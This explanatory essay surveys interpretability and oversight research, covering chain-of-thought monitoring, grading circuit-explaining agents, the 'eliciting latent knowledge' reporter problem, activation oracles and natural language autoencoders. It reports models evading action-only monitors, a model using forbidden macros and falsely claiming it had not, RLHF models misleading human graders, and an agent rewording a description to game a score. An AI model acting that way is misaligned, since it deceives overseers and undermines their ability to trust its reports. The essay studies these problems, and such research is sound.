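Newer models may also need written reasoning less. Wang and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing anything down closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to, so the 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is no longer very reassuring.

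The institute also found that when recent models were told to break out of weak simulated test environments, they more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions. It concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. So developers still have good reason to keep chains of thought readable, but a reward for readability can improve only the reasoning that a model writes down.

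## Automated accounts of circuits scored against experts' accounts

A chain of thought covers only what a model writes down, so researchers also study the computation inside the model. An explanation of that computation names the internal parts that carry out a task, together called a circuit, and describes what each part does. Experts have worked out a few circuits by hand, and AI agents can now attempt this too. The obvious way to grade an agent is to compare its descriptions with the published ones. This treats the experts' paper as the human annotation, so a match is evidence of accuracy only if the experts were right.

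### What researchers claim about a circuit

The best-known circuit completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, produces this answer. Across 100,000 similar sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

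GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, parts that look back from one word to earlier words and carry information forward. Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 of them, which divide the work roughly like this:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Others steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

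The researchers made claims about which heads matter and what each one does. To test whether a head matters, they replaced its activity with activity from sentences containing three unrelated names and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" fell. To test whether the name movers copy names, they calculated what these heads would output if they attended to a single name. That name was among the five most favoured words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

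Wang and colleagues also reported gaps in their account. Two heads make the right answer less likely, and they could only speculate that this helps the model hedge. Some "backup" heads copy names only when the usual name movers are disabled, so the experiment can change what a head does. The circuit also failed the hardest of their tests. Their account is a well-supported hypothesis, but using it as an answer key means treating it as settled.

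### An agent graded against published papers

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits from earlier papers. Two of the circuits, from different models, perform the Mary-and-John task. The other four handle one task each: predicting an end year later than a start year, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour, and tracking which box holds which object.

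The agent was given the parts of each circuit and had to find out what each one did. It could check which words a head attended to, see which output words a part favoured, or replace a part's activity with activity from another sentence. For each part, it proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments to choose between them, and wrote a description. Claude then grouped the parts that seemed to do the same job. A second model, GPT-5, matched each description to one in the original paper, and the agent scored a point if the paper had given the matching description to the same part.

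The agent did fairly well, though it rarely matched the experts completely. But a much simpler system, in which Claude was given a fixed set of results and wrote its descriptions in one pass, did about as well. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per part and invented new sentences to test its ideas, but this work didn't count towards its score. For example, it checked whether a head that finds the recipient of a gift still works when a company sends a proposal to a client.

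Some points are also easy to get. The paper on tracking boxes put 40 of its 64 heads into one group, so a system that gave all 64 that group's description would score 62.5%. A raw score means little without this kind of baseline, which is like always pointing at the centre of a photograph.

### When the published description is doubtful

An earlier paper had described one head in Pythia-160M, the second model for the Mary-and-John task, as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

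Suppose the agent correctly reports that this head often attends to tokens other than the previous one. GPT-5 will probably match that report to a different description from the paper, and the agent will lose the point. A system that wrote "previous-token head" would get it. The less accurate answer scores higher, as in the example of the husky and the snow, except that here experts in neural networks wrote the answer key.

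A head might behave one way in sentences about Mary and John and another way elsewhere, so the 42% doesn't prove the paper wrong about its own task. The evidence about the box-tracking circuit is more direct, because Haklay and colleagues tested its 40 "value fetcher" heads on 500 examples of the circuit's own task. These heads are supposed to attend to the object in the box that the question names. One head attended most to the correct object in 90% of the examples, another did so in only 2%, and 28 of the 40 did so in fewer than half. Some of these heads may still help in combination, but the single description doesn't fit them all.

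A description can fit every sentence in an experiment and still be wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a neuron that makes a model use the masculine form when translating into Spanish. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, "responds to doctors" and "responds to men" fit equally well, although only the first would show that the model infers gender from profession. Researchers need sentences that distinguish the two. An agent that found such sentences might improve on the published description but score lower because its answer differed.

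### An answer key the agent may have read

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude to describe the Mary-and-John circuit without tools or web access. It named the three main name movers and the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and gave their exact positions in the network. GPT-5, the judge, could also describe parts of the circuit from memory. During the experiments Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the paper's terms, so readers of the results would have had little reason to suspect that it could already describe the circuit.

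To test whether Claude was relying on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Claude's score barely changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped substantially, so it was using the evidence to some extent. Its score could have held steady before that because Claude was filling gaps from memory, or because it could still make out the pattern.

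Claude didn't recognise the box-tracking paper, but from one example sentence it guessed a mechanism similar to the one the paper reported. Such a guess draws on the same human writing that shapes the experts' expectations. If a model solved the task in a way nobody had thought of, both the guess and the experts' account could be wrong.

### Swapping two heads

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs no published description. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. Each head has one set of weights that determines which positions it attends to and another that determines what it copies from them. They swapped each set separately and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. The distance between two heads is the average of the two changes, based on 40 examples per task.

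They then scored each way of grouping the heads. For a single head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group:

score = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average over all the heads for five of the six tasks.

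| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Tracking boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups scored higher than the agent's average on all five tasks, although only just on coloured objects. The agent's best run beat the experts on three tasks. The best of fifteen groupings will always score higher than the average, but a researcher can use the swap test to find it without consulting a paper. On the box-tracking task, the experts did much better than any of the agent's runs. Their groups scored well there despite the doubts about the value fetchers, so a poor description doesn't always mean a poor grouping.

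The test can't check the descriptions themselves, so the score would stay the same if someone renamed the name movers "verb detectors". Two heads with little influence on the output would also look interchangeable, whatever they did. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

An explanation can also be judged by what it predicts, which requires no expert answer key. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system at Anthropic called CHIVE that does this for explanations of a model's behaviour, not of its internal parts.

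One CHIVE case concerns a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The model Gemma-3-27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, possibly because of the names "max" and "min". When CHIVE replaced them with "a" and "b" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

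CHIVE finds such cases by sampling 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A language model flags surprising behaviour, then an agent runs 5 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt, and writes an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues call these explanations "often compelling" but expect many to be incomplete or partly wrong, so they grade predictions about particular edits without using the explanations. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. They exclude cases in between.

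The false claims come from ideas the agent thought promising enough to test, so a reader who judged by plausibility alone would accept many of them.

The researchers used 1,294 of these claims about Gemma to test three tools that describe a model's internal activity, including one that translates it into text. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated how likely each claim was to be true, with or without a tool's description. None of the tools helped, changing its AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across various settings. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but those from the text-producing tool stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. A person reading them could easily assume that causal link, and might be wrong.

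Anthropic uses similar tools when it reports on the safety of its models. A finding that a model "viewed" a way around its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought the workaround was illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues argue that such causal claims should count only as suggestive evidence until someone tests them experimentally.

They also trained models on the results. Models trained to predict the effects of edits improved on new cases, including ones from a different source. Training on the written explanations worked less well. The trained models' explanations helped weaker models predict behaviour but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used CHIVE to make training data with another model,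 again relying on measured changes in behaviour.

CHIVE still depends partly on human expectations. An AI judge keeps only claims with a concrete mechanism, because the researchers wouldn't expect anyone to predict effects that no reader could put into words. This filter could exclude the unfamiliar causes that an expert would miss, although the tools were no more helpful on the unfiltered claims. Most of the behaviours are also simple, and anyone with access to the model could run the edit instead of asking for an explanation. The test is useful as practice for questions that no clean experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

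### Models trained on known rules

Researchers can also build the answer key into the model, as in the planted-answer tests with pictures. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small networks made from short programs, so they could look up each part's role in the program. They left out the Mary-and-John task because an agent might remember it. Their agent named the right type of role for 79% of the parts and correctly described 83% of the tasks, using the best underlying model for each measure.

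Checking an agent's answer against a correct answer key doesn't show how the agent reached that answer. On 31 of the tasks, a general-purpose coding agent and Khan and colleagues' more structured agent each described the task correctly about 77% of the time. But the general-purpose agent changed part of the network to test its ideas in only 15 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the network.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) deals with the related problem that a tool can look useful when simply asking the model would have worked. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled facts, using a rule based on one to four of them. One group of models learned to explain the real rule, another learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and a third learned no explanations.

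Their example is a model deciding whether to violate a safety policy. The real rule depends on whether oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high. In the false explanation, it depends on whether the user is unauthorised, the request is complex and the trust score is low. A reader could not tell from the wording that this explanation is false, and might well find it the more natural of the two.

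An agent saw ten of a trained model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and wrote down a rule. Another language model used that rule to predict the trained model's decisions in 90 new cases, and the table shows the percentage it predicted correctly. Relevance patching is related to the gradient method but more elaborate, and circuit tracing is similar to the method Lindsey and colleagues used for 36 + 59.

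| Information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| With the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| With relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| With gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| With circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they gave no explanation or a false one, relevance patching worked best, beating the decisions alone by about 4 to 5 points, and by about 10 points when the agent saw only three decisions. Rules with four facts were hard for every method. On these rules, for models that gave no explanation, relevance patching was right 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the decisions alone.

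Relevance patching was better at finding the right facts than these figures suggest. For models without explanations, the F1 between the facts in the agent's rule and those in the real rule rose from 61.6% to 78.4%. The agent often identified the relevant facts but not the exact thresholds, such as a risk above 70.

Circuit tracing and the other tools gave no reliable benefit. In an analysis of one scenario, Zhong and colleagues found that whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, beyond the effects of which fact it was and its value. For the tools that didn't help, the figure was at most about 2%. Several of those tools gave scores that depended mainly on which fact was being scored. A description built from their output could reasonably summarize the subject of the decision while containing almost nothing about how the model made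 it.

These are small models with artificial rules, and the reasons behind a real model's behaviour don't come as ten labelled facts. Planted behaviour can also make a tool look better than it is. Karvonen and colleagues note that the tools they tested had succeeded in earlier studies with planted behaviour, partly because the planted material was clearly unrelated to the prompt. They didn't test gradient methods, so CHIVE neither confirms nor contradicts the gains in *Pando*.

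### Experts' descriptions that scored below a program's

Automated accounts of units smaller than circuits can score higher than experts' accounts. In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of descriptions of 27 features in a small Gemma model, similar to those in the study of 36 + 59. Experts wrote the first set, using a website that let them test sentences and turn features up or down. An AI agent with similar tools wrote the second. The third came from Delphi, a widely used program that shows a language model some texts that activate a feature and prompts it to say what they have in common.

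For the main score, called detection, a language model reads a description and predicts which sentences will activate the feature. The experts' descriptions averaged 58%, the agent's 81% and Delphi's 85%. On a third measure, based on numerical representations of the text, the experts' descriptions scored 86%, close to the 88% for both automated methods.

Delphi described one feature as "The phrase 'so far'", and this description scored 97.5% on detection. The expert had found that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", but the expert's description scored 59%. That description also covers "so far", so a scorer that applied it properly should have classified those sentences correctly. Unless the test contained many sentences with the other phrases in which the feature did not activate, most of the drop in score must come from the scorer. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the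 extra conditions confused it. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, raise the opposite worry, that a high score may reflect the scoring model's own skill at spotting patterns.

Detection has an advantage over an expert answer key because it compares predictions with what the feature does. In practice, it rewards a short rule that one particular language model can apply to a sentence, which is a form of legibility to a model rather than to a human. The agent adapted to that model, and in one run it reworded its description 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain without investigating the feature any further.

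The low scores don't prove the experts were right. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the experts' descriptions better by criteria they set themselves, and 27 features is a small sample. But some of the disagreements are easy to test. An expert said one feature anticipated a next word related to applications and scored 55%, while Delphi described the text before that word and scored 85.5%. Turning the feature up and reading what the model writes would help show whether the expert was right. The agent had a tool for this but rarely used it because the results didn't raise its score.

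## An explainer trained on human answers and the problem of hidden knowledge

When an expert and a program disagree about a feature in a small model, someone can run another experiment to see which is right. That may not be possible with a model that knows more than people do about what is happening in the world. People could train it to answer their questions by grading its answers, but they can grade only what they can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses but doesn't report.

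### A diamond, a camera and a reporter

In their thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in the video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then looks for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly. Many of its plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video.

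Suppose a plan ends with a thief taking the diamond and leaving a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the video looks perfect. To predict that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must have taken the trick into account somehow. In that sense it has the information that the diamond is gone, and Christiano and colleagues want a way to extract it.

An added component, called the reporter, reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train it on easy cases, including clumsy attempts at tampering, where they are confident of the right answer. They hope it will then answer correctly in cases they can't judge.

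Training might produce a direct translator, which puts into words what the predictor has represented about the diamond. It might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and answers with that.

In an invented example, people correctly answer all 1,000 training questions about the vault. The AI then starts using cleverer plans, and in 50 later cases the diamond is gone but everyone who watches the video thinks it is safe.

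| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions answered correctly | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Later questions answered correctly | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Later answers that human graders accept | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The translator answers all 1,050 questions correctly but agrees with people on only 95% of them. The simulator always agrees with people, so it is wrong about the 50 missing diamonds, and human graders would prefer it because of those 50 answers.

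### Why more human labels don't help

The two reporters would still score the same on more questions of the same kind, because they give the same answer whenever people are right. Adding the 50 later questions to the training would favour the simulator, since people would label them wrongly. Occasional labelling mistakes would have the same effect. If people had got 10 of the 1,000 training questions wrong, the simulator would copy the mistakes and still score 1,000, while the translator would score 990.

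One proposed remedy is to take the labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. A viewer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the trick, and so will a reporter that imitates that viewer.

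Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a better simulator that imitates a viewer patient enough to check for all 100 flaws. It would do as well as the translator on the operator's questions, but it would miss a trick based on something no person knows, such as an undiscovered physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory. The operator can't provide examples of such tricks.

AI assistants might teach the operator more physics. But Christiano and colleagues think that training a network to make good predictions could be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any research people can follow. The AI guarding the vault could then still know more than the people labelling its data, however much help they had.

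### Why the simulator might be easier to learn

When both reporters fit the labels equally well, which one training produces depends on which is easier to find. At first the translator seems simpler, because it only has to look up a fact that the predictor has already computed, while the simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions.

But the simulator's complexity depends only on people, while the translator's depends on how far the AI's concepts are from ours. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at each point in space, the translator can go through the points until it finds the diamond. If the predictor represents atoms, or the fields of particle physics, the translator needs long rules for turning these into "diamond" and "pedestal". At some point the rules become more complex than a model of a person, and a penalty on complexity would favour the simulator.

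Christiano and colleagues don't think such a deep mismatch in the AI's physics is very likely. They worry more about a messy mismatch, in which much of the AI's internal activity doesn't correspond to anything people would recognise as a concept.

Another proposed remedy is for developers to penalise a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the finished video, because its answers depend on what viewers will see. The translator can use an earlier stage, once the predictor has computed where the diamond is.

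The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and who will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has inferred that the camera is rigged, it can predict with certainty that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it cannot yet predict whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict what people will believe has the advantage, and it reports that the diamond is safe.

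Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however training shaped the AI, so they rejected a proposal if they could describe one possible case in which it failed. These counterexamples show that the proposals are not guaranteed to work, but not that ordinary training would usually produce a simulator. Christiano put the chance that the kind of method they wanted exists at about 50%.

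The Alignment Research Center also ran a contest for new ideas. One entry described in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and the other with it stolen. A pure simulator has to give the same answer to both, so the entry proposes rewarding reporters whose answers differ between the two. But the situations will also differ in other ways, and a reporter could earn the reward by responding to one of those instead.

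### The reply that concepts are shared

One reply is that a capable predictor of diamond videos will probably have the concept "diamond", because the concept is useful for the task. Christiano and colleagues accept that language models may "mostly think in terms of the same concepts as humans", but they think some of the models' thinking could also be quite alien. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, includes a general version of the reply among the field's core hypotheses, which is that different networks trained on the same world tend to arrive at similar representations of it. The survey also lists as an open problem how interpretations relate to what is really in the model.

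If the concepts are shared, then the translator is short and a complexity penalty favours it. The reply therefore answers the counterexample about atoms and fields well. Some of the evidence on arithmetic also supports it, since Llama-3.1-8B counts months by ordinary addition, although researchers had reason to expect a stranger method.

But even if a model shares our concepts, training may not find a reporter that answers accurately. "What people will believe" is also a useful concept, especially for a model that has learned from human writing or human approval, and a reporter could look it up as easily as the position of the diamond. The model may also share our concepts about diamonds but not about the tasks where people most need help. The networks that predicted patients' race from X-rays used a signal that radiologists could not see or name.

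### Hidden answers and persuasive wrong ones

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Mallen and colleagues, tested a small version of the problem by training models to answer wrongly when the context carried a particular marker. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the result, simple probes of a model's internal activity could recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong.

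This result is encouraging, but the test used planted answers, which were known in advance. The same check is impossible for the 50 later questions about the vault, because nobody has the correct labels.

Later work made the hidden information harder to find. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. They could recover the word both with and without looking inside the model. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a second persona within the model, and this persona has direct access to the same internal states.

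Researchers have also tested whether training on human approval makes models more correct or just more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied question answering and programming. After the models were trained on an imperfect reward that stood in for human approval, people approved more of the models' wrong answers.

For comparison, the researchers also rewarded models only for giving correct answers or writing programs that passed every test. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the models had not been rewarded for their explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". This was reasonable, because a correct answer with a poor explanation gives a reader little reason to accept it. But anyone choosing between the models by approval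 would have undervalued the accurate one.

A case from 2026 suggests that a model can also tailor its output to a grader without saying so. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic told it not to use macros, which are shorthand commands, in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it hadn't. The model never mentioned a grader in anything it wrote, and the evidence that it was trying to mislead one came from a tool that translates its internal activity into text.

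### Oracles that answer questions about activations

These tools are the closest thing in practice to Christiano and colleagues' reporter. They start from activations, the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes a text, whereas Kim and Lee's translator rewrote a solver's written working.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In their example, a model plays a game in which it must lead the user to the word "tree" without saying it, and one of these oracles identifies both the word and the aim of the game. Adding more varied training data improved the oracles, even on tests very unlike that data.

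*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training material, which consists of question-and-answer conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and an exercise in predicting the words before or after the point where the activations came from. In the conversations, the developers know the answers because an instruction in the text reveals them. As with the reporter, they train on questions they can answer and hope the result carries over to questions they can't.

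An oracle can also do well without reporting anything hidden. Activations contain a lot of information about the surrounding text, so the oracle can reconstruct that text and then answer as any reader would. Researchers call this text inversion. In the vault example, such an oracle would recover the video and describe what a viewer would conclude from it, so it would be a human simulator. *Building Better Activation Oracles* says this possibility makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes using better conversations and activations from several layers and positions, but says the largest gains will probably come from a better training task that needs no labelled answers.

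### Explanations that have to rebuild the activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Anthropic whose reward does not use human answers. The system uses two further copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a close reconstruction, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

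They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the FVE is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The trained systems reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

Human expectations still come in at the start. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one stopped. The verbalizer learned to imitate these descriptions before the main training. It therefore starts out giving another model's guess about what a reader of that text would have in mind, and this alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this stage introduces unknown biases. But when they left it out, some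 early runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising, so the reward alone doesn't keep the text readable.

In one of several checks of the explanations, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. In about half of the attempts, the model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house".

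A second edit is better evidence, because it didn't mention the output the researchers were looking for. The user had asked for an odd number, but the instructions said even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and editing the activation to match made odd numbers much more common. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public service.

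The explanations have also helped researchers find real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AI auditors with the tool found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model in 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the data that had implanted it. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time. On 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, the explanations also showed signs that Claude thought it was being tested, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues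 checked these signs by making the prompts of eleven tests more realistic and measuring again. In every test the signs became less common or stayed level, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

### What a good reconstruction doesn't show

The explanations often contain false details. One wrongly listed "Wearing my white jacket" as a phrase in the text. Statements about the general theme are more often true than specific ones, and claims that recur at several points in a text are more reliable than those that appear once. Readers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what was happening inside the model in this way.

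Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although training should remove claims that make reconstruction worse. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to tell which individual claims were true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) reports that unsupported details increase under this kind of training, even as the explanations become more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen's alternative scores a text by the whole range of activations that would fit it, instead of by one reconstructed activation. On three model families, it kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

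In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the more basic objection that a text can identify an activation well enough for a close reconstruction while describing it wrongly. In the vault example, suppose the verbalizer writes "the guard is asleep" whenever the predictor represents a hacked camera. The reconstructor can learn this association and rebuild the activation perfectly, but a human reader would worry about the guard and trust the camera.

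Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. These tests wouldn't expose the false statement in the sleeping guard example, because it means the same thing in French. Editing the text and observing the model's behaviour is a better check.

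*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in an explanation by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. A claim can meet both criteria without describing how the model later uses the information. In the CHIVE tests, a tool that turned activations into text didn't help Claude predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

Secret words give a cleaner test of whether these tools find anything beyond the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying the word. The verbalizers had learned only from the original models, before this training, but they still named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. They couldn't have copied it from the models' text. A verbalizer could still guess "moon" from a hint about the tides,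 as a person would, so the result doesn't completely rule out a simulator.

Developers need such tools more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

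A translator's errors do less harm when people can check its claims. Someone can go to the vault and look if a translation mentions a hacked camera, but if it mentions only a quiet night, readers can't tell from the text whether the diamond is safe or the translator left out the hack.

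## Checking chess and mathematics that people did not expect

Chess and mathematics allow a direct check, much as someone can visit the vault to see whether the diamond is there, whatever the camera shows. A player can play on from a strange move to see who wins, and a program can check a proof that no expert would have written. Neither result depends on whether the reasoning looks human. But a good move or a valid proof doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

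### Looking for known ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. Its neural network takes a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search then explores where those moves lead and chooses a line of play.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether AlphaZero's network represented concepts that people already use. They took definitions from Stockfish, a chess program with hand-written rules for judging positions, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained a probe for each concept on up to 100,000 positions.

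The network had learned many of the concepts. Most became much easier to read from it after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and its relative values for the pieces ended up close to those in chess textbooks. This is good evidence that a system can learn human concepts without human examples.

But the probes could find only concepts on the list. As AlphaZero improved, its activity first matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely and then less closely. AlphaZero may have developed a better idea of a threat, or stopped representing threats in a form the probe could read, and a score against Stockfish's definition can't distinguish between the two. McGrath and colleagues also searched for patterns without the list, but could not explain most of those they found in the later layers. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses a concept to choose its moves.

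### Extracting ideas that nobody has named

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) started from AlphaZero's choices instead of a list of human concepts. It later appeared in *PNAS* as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. They then looked for a set of weights, v, that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step:

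v · (activity in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activity in a rejected line)

The dot means multiplying each number in the network's activity by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the activity has only three numbers. After one move, it is (2, 1, 0) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 0) in the rejected one. After two moves, it is (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). With the weights (1, 0, 0), the preferred line scores 2 and then 3, while the rejected line scores 1 both times, so the first number alone separates the two lines. In the real network, a layer can have 16,384 numbers, and the method favours weights that are mostly zero. Each set of weights is a candidate concept.

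Many candidate concepts were useless outside a single position or already familiar to people, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. This student network trained on some positions that illustrated the concept and then tried others. Students learned much more from these examples than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

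The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its weights more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. A concept could pass because grandmasters rarely use it, even if some of them know it.

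### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tested whether people could learn the concepts. Four of the world's strongest players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated or described the concept in words.

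| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
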